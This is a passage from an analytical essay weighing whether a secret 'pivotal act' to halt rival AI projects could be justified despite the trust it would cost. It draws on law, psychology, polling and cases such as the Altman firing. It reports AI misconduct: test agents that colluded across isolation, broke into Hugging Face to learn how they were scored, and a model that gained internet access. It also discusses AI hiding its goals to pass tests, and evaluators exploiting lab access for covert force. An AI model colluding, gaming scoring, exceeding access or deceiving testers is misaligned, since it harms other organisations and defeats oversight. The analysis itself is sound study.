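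Manufactured approval might still make people less likely to resist the new order or to rebuild dangerous AI in secret. To that extent, it would improve safety as much as genuine approval would. But manufacturing it would also be an abuse of power, which is one of the ways a successful pivotal act can end badly.

### Choices that only success could justify

Some choices seem impossible to justify until their outcome is known. In his essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with serious claims on him to pursue his art. The painter cannot know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams suggests that only success could justify the choice, so nobody can say at the time whether it is justified.

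How much a failure counts against the painter depends on its cause. If an injury on the journey stops him from painting, the project fails through outside bad luck, and nobody learns whether he was right about himself. If he arrives, paints and turns out to be mediocre, he was wrong. A pivotal act could fail in either way. A chance discovery might interrupt a sound plan, or the AI might turn out to be misaligned. Outsiders who saw only the failure often couldn't tell which had happened, and they would have good reason to prepare for a misaligned AI.

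Williams supports the reply less than he seems to. He says that even a successful painter gains no right to have the people he wronged accept his account, and that if he fails, he has nothing to say to them. Success changes how the painter can regard his own life, but however good his paintings are, the family he left may still have good reason to blame him.

One could reject moral luck and judge people by what they could reasonably expect. Chwang describes both approaches while discussing a person who dies before giving the consent that everyone expected. The interference was wrong if we judge it by what happened, since the consent never came, but permissible if we judge it by what people could reasonably expect. He doesn't choose between the approaches, but he insists that nobody may switch between them in the middle of an argument.

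A supporter of pivotal acts may be tempted to judge a group by its results if it succeeds, saying that success vindicates it, but by its expectations if it fails, saying that it deserves understanding because its bet was a good one. If groups are judged by their expectations, a reckless group that got lucky gets no credit for its luck, and a careful group that failed may be blameless. But even a blameless group is hard to trust if it would make the same bet again.

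### Breaking the rule in the open

A model from constitutional law comes closer to the reply than anything in the debate about consent. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross asks what officials should do when an emergency seems to demand something that the law forbids. Under his extra-legal measures model, an official who believes that breaking the law is necessary to protect the public may break it, but must then openly admit what they did. The public decides, directly or through its legislature and courts, whether to approve the act, for example by passing an act of indemnity, or to punish the official.

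Gross wants to keep emergencies from changing the law. If judges stretch a rule to cover each emergency, the next government can use the stretched rule in calmer times, whereas a rule that an official plainly breaks stays as it was. Officials can't be sure of approval, so they also have a reason to break the law only when the need is great enough to risk their careers and perhaps their freedom. One weakness of the model, even in an ordinary democracy, is that a frightened public may approve too readily.

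Abraham Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is the classic example. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April, he called Congress to meet on July 4. In the eleven weeks before that date, without waiting for Congress, he declared a blockade of Southern ports, authorised the army to hold people without bringing them before a court, called for more than 42,000 three-year volunteers and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. When Congress met, he told it that he had taken the military measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them.

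In August Congress approved Lincoln's orders concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers, as if it had authorised them beforehand. It left out the detentions, which it did not authorise by law until March 1863. That delay makes the example more convincing because it shows Congress could withhold approval. The Supreme Court later upheld the blockade by five votes to four, and the dissenters thought ships seized before Congress acted in July had been taken unlawfully. Lincoln's disclosure was also incomplete, since he did not tell Congress until May 1862 that he had advanced two million dollars of public money to private citizens without its permission. He took most of these measures against the seceded states, which had almost no one in the Congress that judged his actions.

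NATO's war over Kosovo fits less well. In 1999 the alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. An independent commission initiated by the Swedish government reported the following year that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the United Nations Security Council had not authorised it. The commission called it justified because diplomatic options had run out and because the bombing freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression. In Simmons's terms, these are reasons to think the war was justified, but they do not show that NATO had a right to wage it. The second reason also depends on the result, so the commission could not have given it if the bombing had failed.

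The commission also had no power to bind anyone. Russia proposed a Security Council resolution demanding an end to the bombing. It lost by twelve votes to three, and three of the countries doing the bombing could have vetoed it anyway. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, but the court found that it lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the war was lawful.

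Gross's model requires that the actor disclose what it did, that a judge able to refuse approval still exist after the act, and that the actor remain open to punishment. Lincoln largely met these conditions, while NATO met them only in part.

| Condition | Lincoln in 1861 | NATO in 1999 | Successful pivotal act | Exposed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mostly, within three months | Yes, from the start | Possible, but only afterward | Others reveal it, or the failure does |
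| A judge able to refuse | Congress, which approved only part | A commission without power; a Council with NATO vetoes | Only if the group gives up control first | Governments and courts, still in place |
| Liability to punishment | Impeachment or electoral defeat | Very little | Only if the group submits to it | Yes |

Disclosure is the easiest of these for a successful group, which could publish everything once secrecy no longer mattered. The other two require the group to give up the power that made the act work. Suppose it hands control to an assembly of governments, which votes to condemn the act and let AI projects resume. Obeying would bring back the danger the group acted to end, so the people most convinced that the act was necessary would find it hardest to obey. But if the group refuses, the assembly never had real power to judge the act.

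A group could try to bind itself in advance, perhaps by designing its AI to transfer control to a named body as soon as the danger had passed. This is the strongest way to combine Soares's handover with Gross's model, and it would make a successful act less frightening. But outsiders couldn't inspect the arrangement beforehand without learning of the plan, so it couldn't reassure them until the act was over. Unlike Lincoln, a private laboratory would also hold no elected office with known limits, and it might have to choose who judged it, whereas Congress had existed long before Lincoln's emergency.

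An exposed failure satisfies the last two conditions almost automatically, because governments and courts survive it and can punish the group. They would be judging a broken rule while the danger still existed, so later approval raises only the value of success in the break-even formula. For a group with a 60 percent chance of succeeding, raising that value from 0.8 to 0.9 would add six percentage points to the overall chance of safety, but the loss of trust after a failure would stay the same. A failed group that confessed at once and accepted its punishment might lose less trust than one caught lying, but not because the people it had hoped to save were grateful.

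## Whether people reward a success they cannot see

Anyone who expects humanity to thank a group for a successful pivotal act is predicting public opinion. Gratitude would affect safety, whether or not it conferred any right. People who believed the act had prevented a catastrophe would have a reason to keep dangerous AI projects closed, while those who thought the danger was imaginary would want their data centres back, and some would start building again.

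The prediction would come true only if people were willing to forgive secrecy and force that had worked, and knew that they had worked. The second condition is harder to meet because people can see the damage done in preventing a catastrophe, but not the catastrophe that was prevented. Researchers have studied both conditions, though never for anything like a pivotal act.

### Forgiving secrecy

The best evidence for the reply comes from experiments on secret operations abroad. Myrick ran three in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults, and reports them in *Why So Secretive?* (2020). Everyone read about two invented crises, a dictator who tortured his people and a civil war that threatened to spread. In the first experiment, the US government responded with either money and weapons or a small military force. Myrick randomly varied whether it informed the American public or kept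 the operation completely secret. People rated their approval from 1 to 7, then read whether the operation had succeeded after a year and rated their approval again.

Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by 0.6 points. Afterward it lowered approval by less than 0.2, while success raised it by 1.2. Across the three experiments, success mattered between 2.5 and 6.5 times as much as secrecy. Myrick's estimates for the first experiment imply these average ratings, on a scale where 4 is the midpoint:

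| Result | Public informed | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Failure | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Americans therefore forgive a good deal of secrecy when an operation works, as the reply predicts. But they gave a secret success only lukewarm approval, perhaps because every version of the story included many civilian deaths. They rated a secret failure more than a point lower, and the trust objection concerns failure.

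The reason for the secrecy also matters. In the third experiment, Myrick told some people that military experts had agreed secrecy would make no difference to the result. The penalty for secrecy was then 0.9 points before the result and still more than 0.5 after it. Her later study, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023), found that Americans accept secret talks more readily when secrecy makes an agreement more likely, and less readily when a government wants to avoid criticism at home. A group planning a pivotal act would have both motives, since a warning would let its targets prepare and the public object. Whether people forgave the group might depend on which motive they believed. The evidence is mixed, however. In Myrick's second experiment, people told that more than 80 percent of the public opposed the intervention approved of it less, but secrecy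 did not anger them significantly more than it otherwise would have.

These results apply most directly to Americans judging a pivotal act by their own government against foreign projects. They don't show how people in a country like the imaginary one would react. Myrick also told her respondents that the operation had succeeded, so they never had to decide whether to believe that it had.

### Judging a decision by its result

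People tend to judge a choice by how it turned out, even when they know that chance decided the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a series of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy. His physician decided to go ahead, although 8 percent of patients died from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, even though the physician had known the same things in both versions. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no.

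*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. The gap was wider, with averages of 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but it also influenced the 44 who thought it should not.

Aiyer and colleagues also varied who made the decision. When the operation succeeded, physicians and patients got almost the same rating. When it failed, the average rating was 0.90 if the patient had chosen the operation and 0.45 if the physician had. If this pattern holds more widely, someone who takes a risk on another person's behalf gets no extra credit for success but extra blame for failure. A group attempting a pivotal act would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone.

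Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes close to measuring trust. They asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine that a classmate chose decks of cards for both of them. Each draw would win them $20 apiece or nothing. The students said how much they would pay, or want to receive, to let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In half of the cases, the losing classmate had chosen better, by abandoning an unknown deck after it produced a losing card. The stakes were small and imaginary, and nobody had broken a promise. Still, the result suggests that a group would lose trust if its well-judged attempt failed through bad luck.

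Withdrawing trust in this way would not always be a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that when observers don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Outsiders would know very little about how a secret group had reached its decision.

Their experiment with gambles gives the reply more support. Forty students learned what gambles would have paid, then rated people's decisions to turn them down. One man took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. So people do give credit for avoiding a loss if they can see the loss. The effect was about half as large as that of money people actually won or failed to win. The students also knew for certain what would have happened, because a roulette wheel had settled it, and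 nothing comparable would show people what a prevented catastrophe would have done.

### Prevention without credit

Voters rarely see the disaster a government has prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American counties voted in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They collected data on damage from natural disasters, on federal relief afterward, and on federal spending to prepare, such as flood control and emergency training. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

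Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Over the two decades to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

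Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward disaster preparedness. Confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the reason, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief spending won votes only when the money went to individuals, not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may also ignore prevention because they cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without it, but they could not test this directly. A successful pivotal act would have both disadvantages, since everyone would share its benefit and nobody could see it.

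The comparison may be too favourable to a pivotal act, which could destroy businesses in a way that flood defences rarely do. But few voters have heard of a flood-control grant, while everybody would hear about a pivotal act, and publicity sometimes earns credit for prevention. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters, working with local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those communities than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the places could explain this.

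People also support prevention more readily after a recent disaster. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 percent of California's voters approved a bond measure for flood control, including many in Los Angeles, which most of the work would not protect. Such concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as the top priority. The two questions differed, which exaggerates the drop. But concern fell even among people who had lived through the flood, and the people saved by a pivotal act would have no disaster to remember.

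Even a well-publicized effort to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory and so, as The Conversation explains, would have read 2000 as 1900. Newsday recounts that members of both parties in Congress monitored the repairs together and that President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the government's work. The new year arrived without a disaster. According to TIME, people's relief soon turned to mockery, and they called the problem a hoax and the repairs a waste of time. This danger was unusually easy to demonstrate, because anyone with an unrepaired program could set its clock forward and watch what happened. The repairs also shut down nobody's project. A group that had stopped a superintelligence before it existed would find its actions much harder to justify.

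Suppose people decided that a pivotal act had been a response to a hoax, and enough of them resumed building that the chance of a safe outcome after a success fell from 0.8 to 0.6. In the hopeful case, where the world already has an even chance without an act, the break-even probability would rise from 0.51 to 0.76. For someone who thinks the world's present course is nearly hopeless, it would rise only from 0.06 to 0.08. So for anyone with moderate hopes for cooperation, a success that people don't believe in could be worth much less than it seems, although the reply is meant to show that success would be worth more.

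### The vaccination ruse and its two audiences

The people who ordered an operation can also consider it a success while others stop trusting someone who had no part in it. The clearest case is the CIA's sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan, which Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann describe in detail. The agency wanted proof that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad before it sent forces into a partner's territory. It planned to compare the DNA of children in the compound with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

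The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired low-ranking health workers without telling them the real purpose. They began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city in March 2011, without Pakistan's health authorities knowing. A few weeks later they moved to the wealthy suburb where bin Laden's compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May. After *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July, the Pakistani Taliban told parents that health workers were CIA spies and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

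Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in places with more and less exposure to an event. Simply comparing vaccination before and after July 2011 would also have picked up the effects of other changes in Pakistan. They took children's vaccination records and birth dates from a household survey, and used the birth dates to calculate how much of each child's early life came after the news. They used each district's vote for an alliance of Islamist parties to estimate how receptive parents there would be to the Taliban's message. The alliance had won 3 percent of the vote nationally in 2008 but more than 20 percent in some districts.

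Suppose, with invented figures, that vaccination fell from 70 to 66 percent in a district with few Islamist voters and from 70 to 48 percent in one with many. Something nationwide could have caused a 4-point fall in both. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann would attribute the other 18 points in the second district to the news and the propaganda that followed. This works only if vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both districts. They found no sign that rates in the real districts had already been diverging.

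They found a rise in polio as well as the relative fall in vaccination of 23 to 39 percent. Districts where support for Islamist parties was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between districts) had about 0.8 more polio cases each, which doubled the average. Vaccination fell further for girls than for boys, as one would expect if parents believed a rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls. The fall was concentrated in districts where many people did not follow or trust mainstream media, and parents there tended to rely on religious leaders or word of mouth. An accurate newspaper article explaining that nearly all health workers were innocent would not have reached many of the parents who most needed to read it.

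The method cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda, because both reached parents at about the same time. It also leaves out any loss of trust that was equal everywhere, so the total loss could be larger than the estimate. Such a loss may not require organised propaganda. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research by Alsan and Wanamaker on the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe its effects. After the study became public, Black men living near Tuskegee used formal medicine less. But medical researchers ran that study themselves, so it was more reasonable to suspect other doctors than to suspect Pakistani vaccinators of working for the CIA.

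For the American government, the hunt for bin Laden had succeeded, and in January 2012 the defence secretary confirmed that Afridi had helped. But Pakistani parents wanted to know whether the person at the door was only a health worker, and bin Laden's death could not reassure them about that. If anything, the operation's success gave them more reason to expect another one. Health workers could not easily prove that they were not spies, since real spies would also have denied it. Afridi's 33-year prison sentence did nothing to help parents tell an honest vaccinator from a false one.

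American opinion was also divided. In January 2013 the deans of twelve leading schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest against using vaccination programmes for spying. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to do it again, but parents in a remote district had no way to check that promise.

Even a successful pivotal act could divide its audiences in the same way. Suppose a group of AI safety researchers had used their reputation to get close to other laboratories. The public might be grateful to them, but every company would wonder what the next outside evaluator to approach it really wanted. Companies and governments can protect themselves better than the Pakistani parents could, by checking credentials, limiting access and hiring their own experts, so the blame might not spread as far. But an agreement on AI could fail if one major government refused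 to admit inspectors, whereas a vaccination campaign can survive many refusals. A company that wanted to avoid inspection would also, like the Taliban, have a motive to spread the mistrust.

### What would count as proof

To persuade people who had lost something through a pivotal act, the group would need to show that a catastrophe had been coming and that nothing milder would have stopped it. The usual way to measure prevention is to compare many cases. Healy and Malhotra could put a value on disaster preparedness because the United States has more than three thousand counties, which had prepared to different degrees and faced repeated disasters. A pivotal act would happen once and affect the whole world, so the group would have no similar case to compare it with.

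The evidence would therefore have to come from the projects the group had stopped. If independent scientists examined another laboratory's AI and found that it was misaligned and nearly powerful enough to be deadly, their findings would do for the public what the roulette wheel did for Baron and Hershey's students. This would work only if the act had left the system intact and the scientists could study it safely. The system might also hide its goals, as Yudkowsky fears, and pass their tests. If the other laboratory had not yet built the dangerous system, the scientists would find only plans and smaller models, and experts could go on disagreeing about those.

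The group could make its case more believable if, before acting, it gave outsiders a dated forecast of the warning signs it expected investigators to find. That would at least show that it had not invented its reasons afterward. The investigators would have to be scientists the group had not chosen, using tools its AI had not built. Otherwise, sceptics could say that a very capable AI had forged the evidence.

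People may believe in a success on much less evidence than this. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments and argues that hints from unnamed officials can raise support for military action by encouraging people to infer that the policy is working. A group or government with good press contacts might win approval in the same way. Hints would be less likely to satisfy a rival government with its own scientists and intelligence services, and that government's cooperation would matter more than public approval.

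Good proof also raises a problem for the reply. If the group had evidence before the act that would convince governments afterward, it could have shown them the evidence first and asked them to stop the dangerous project. If it found the evidence only by stopping the project, it took the risk without knowing the evidence existed. A supporter can answer that governments may need a year to be convinced when the danger is a month away, or that publishing the evidence would teach others to build the same system. Later proof therefore helps the reply most when the group can document the danger in advance but governments could not act in time.

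## Whether trust is already too low to lose

Another reply is that an exposed attempt would anger people but change little, because they already distrust those who say they are making AI safe. A voter who thinks a laboratory's warnings are marketing, or an official who thinks they are a way to win favourable rules, has little trust left to withdraw. This reply lowers D, the trust loss in the break-even formula.

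Americans trust AI companies very little. But the reply works only if they also distrust everyone else who works on AI safety, and if any trust that remains is too small to matter.

### Companies, governments and independent experts

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively had risen from 62 to 67 percent. The figure for companies stayed level only because it rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats while falling from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans.

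Other pollsters asked related questions later in the year. Gallup (2026) included large technology companies in a survey of confidence in institutions. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about efforts to prevent harm, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll about the political parties. Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

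| Survey | When, and how many adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23; 5,119 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% at least some; 59% not too much or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23; 5,119 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 25% at least some; 67% not too much or none |
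| Gallup | June 1–15 | Confidence in large technology companies | 20% a great deal or quite a lot; 38% some; 41% very little or none |
| Lange (Reuters/Ipsos) | September 17–20 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28; 2,140 | Which party would do a better job of handling AI | 39% neither; 23% Democrats; 21% Republicans |
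| Navigator Research | Early October | Three bodies most trusted to regulate AI | 48% independent experts; 33% a new federal agency; 21% AI companies; 17% none of those listed |

None of these questions was specifically about safety-minded actors. A laboratory that stresses safety, such as Anthropic, counts as an AI company and shares the low ratings. A nonprofit that tests AI models for dangers is closer to the independent experts, and more than twice as many people chose those experts as chose the companies. Respondents may have been picturing professors with no stake in the industry, though, and they might think less of evaluators if they knew how many used to work at the laboratories. Still, an exposed attempt would embarrass some of the people the public is most ready to believe.

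Distrust of the companies leaves the cooperative route open and may even help it. Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and so did 57 percent of people who love the technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards at 86 percent in September. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 73 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought safe development mattered more than keeping the United States ahead, while 23 percent thought the opposite. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a later Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters blamed both the administration and Congress for doing too little.

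So the public largely shares safety campaigners' demand that someone outside the AI companies check them. A scandal at one of those companies could strengthen that demand, but a scandal among the people who hope to do the checking would more likely weaken it.

The premise that trust is already low also holds mainly in rich English-speaking countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds almost all the distrust of AI brands in those countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trust the brands exceeds the share who distrust them by about 50 percentage points on average. Trusting a chatbot is different from trusting its maker to respect limits, but an American laboratory caught attacking foreign projects would have a good deal of goodwill to lose abroad.

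### Accusations of self-interest

Some officials and competitors accused safety advocates of bad faith well before 2026. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written to suit one's own business.

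The same month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company's subpoena of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for AI safety laws. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Kwon said the opposition from several such groups raised questions about who was funding them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes both disputes and adds that Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

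In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI professor David Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Another researcher compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The article describes a small community in which funders, evaluators and laboratory staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. For example, a former laboratory researcher founded the evaluator METR, which hired people from organisations close to its funders. According to Transformer, people mostly handle these conflicts in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

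These suspicions support the reply less than they seem to. Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating danger for profit, which is a far less serious charge than planning to disable its rivals by force. An exposed attempt would give him evidence for the more serious charge, much as the CIA's ruse in Pakistan made the Taliban's accusations against vaccinators believable. The close ties that Transformer describes would also make it harder for one group to show that it hadn't known about another's plan.

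Not all officials and rivals distrust the field. At the time of Transformer's article, Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation from which METR grew, was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recounts that OpenAI's relations with Encode improved enough that in 2026 OpenAI's corporate account appeared to endorse an open letter on pacing AI development that Encode had helped to organise. The reply was easier to defend in 2022, when fewer people in power listened to safety advocates.

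### How far low trust can still fall

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and asked how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The bad news had much stronger effects than the good. The only good news that made much difference was that local citizens and environmentalists had joined a board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

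Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to build. People notice a failure because it is a definite event, but are less likely to notice a long period of safe operation. They also give more weight to bad news and find its sources more credible. Distrust sustains itself, because people avoid contact that might change their minds about those they distrust, and interpret what they do see with suspicion. If this also holds for AI, a laboratory whose attempt had failed could not win back trust by behaving well for a few years, and might have to give outsiders the power to shut it down.

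The students were predicting their own reactions, and Slovic's comparison of good news with bad does not show how much bad news affects people who are already suspicious. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined that in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), using a survey of about 400 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good, but the difference depended on people's prior views. Opponents of the food gave bad news much more weight than good news, while the difference was much smaller among supporters. People with no firm view still gave more weight to bad news.

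Applied to AI, this only partly supports the reply. Those who were most suspicious beforehand reported strong reactions to bad news, which seems to contradict the idea that they have no trust left to lose, but a person can call news important because it confirms what they already believed, and their behaviour may hardly change. The people in the middle have more trust to lose, and there are many of them. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that only 21 percent of Americans had no confidence at all in companies to develop AI responsibly, while 38 percent had not too much and 25 percent had some.

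Trust in AI was already low and has fallen further. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Trust in this younger group therefore fell by a third in a year despite starting low, and without anyone having attempted a pivotal act.

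A supporter of the reply can fairly say that fewer people lose trust when it falls from 30 to 20 percent than when it falls from 70 to 20. But the effect on safety depends on what the remaining trust made possible. Even a small loss could end an agreement that a government was barely willing to sign.

### Trust between particular people

Most decisions about safety do not depend on the national average level of trust. When an evaluator asks to examine an unreleased model, a few people at the laboratory decide how much to show. They want to know whether the evaluator will protect their secrets, report fairly and stay within the agreed limits. They can trust the evaluator even if the public distrusts the laboratory's staff.

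An evaluator's access to an AI company is hard to replace. Public trust can recover in the polls within a few months without anyone's help, but an evaluator needs engineers who will answer questions and managers who will risk an embarrassing result. Those people also share information on the understanding that nobody will use it to harm the company. If an evaluator used its access to prepare a pivotal act, companies could deny later evaluators access to the most powerful systems, where independent checking matters most.

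The effect on the break-even probability can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the hopeful case's D of 0.35 comes from lost public trust and half from damaged working relationships. If the reply is right about the public, the first half might shrink from 0.175 to 0.05. D would then fall to 0.225, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.51 to 0.40. A break-even probability of 0.31 would require a D of 0.15, so the reply would also have to be at least partly right about working relationships.

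Someone who thinks those relationships are worthless too should also be less hopeful about the baseline, because people who trust nobody were never very likely to cooperate. With D at 0.15, lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces the break-even probability to 0.23. But the argument then rests mostly on pessimism about cooperation rather than on how people would react to an attempt.

### The removal of Sam Altman

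The clearest case of a failed surprise move by people whom outsiders saw as safety-minded is the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the company's six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, most of them making the threat within three days of the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their board seats.

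Later accounts make the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman look less like a plot to slow AI than early commentators supposed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, explained the decision on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors kept their plan secret because they believed Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

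Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from one colleague. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. He said he had not expected the staff to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

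The directors' main complaint was therefore about honesty, and they worried about safety partly because they could not rely on what Altman told them about it. But the mission influenced how they behaved once the plan went wrong. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner answered that a collapse could be consistent with its mission. Employees who heard this could reasonably wonder what else the directors would sacrifice for the mission.

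The directors' influence would not have shown up in any poll. Few members of the public could have named them, but they had legal authority over the most prominent AI company in the world, and they lost it in under a week. Sutskever did not return to the board, and in May 2024 he left the company along with Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

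The failed dismissal is probably not to blame for all of this. Commercial pressure might have pushed safety work aside anyway, and employees who defended Altman were about to sell shares at a high price. Cooperation with outsiders also continued. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test major models before release. The damage stayed mostly inside one company. But the directors had used a power they actually had, against one executive, and had harmed nobody's property. A group that attempted a pivotal act could not say any of this in its defense.

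### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. People outside both companies learned of the intrusion. It was not a pivotal act, because no person had told the agents to do it and they were not trying to stop anyone from building AI.

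According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible for the attack and said so. It also stopped using the research model involved, and Altman said the company had paused training. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for radical transparency and asked for $100 million to help the platform's users defend themselves. Astral Codex Ten notes that both companies had an interest in how people understood the attack. Hugging Face presented it as an argument for openly available models, one of which it had used to analyse the attack afterward.

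Soon afterwards, an outside investigation by METR (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. This finding mattered for trust because it made a hidden human plan less likely, whereas investigators of an exposed pivotal act would find such a plan.

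On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. These pauses delayed the company's work and gave outsiders some evidence that it took the problem seriously. California still sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

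Public opinion changed somewhat in the months after the break-in. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange describes, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. A change of that size could be mostly sampling error. Concern about AI as a political issue grew more clearly. Navigator Research found that 7 percent of Americans placed AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October.

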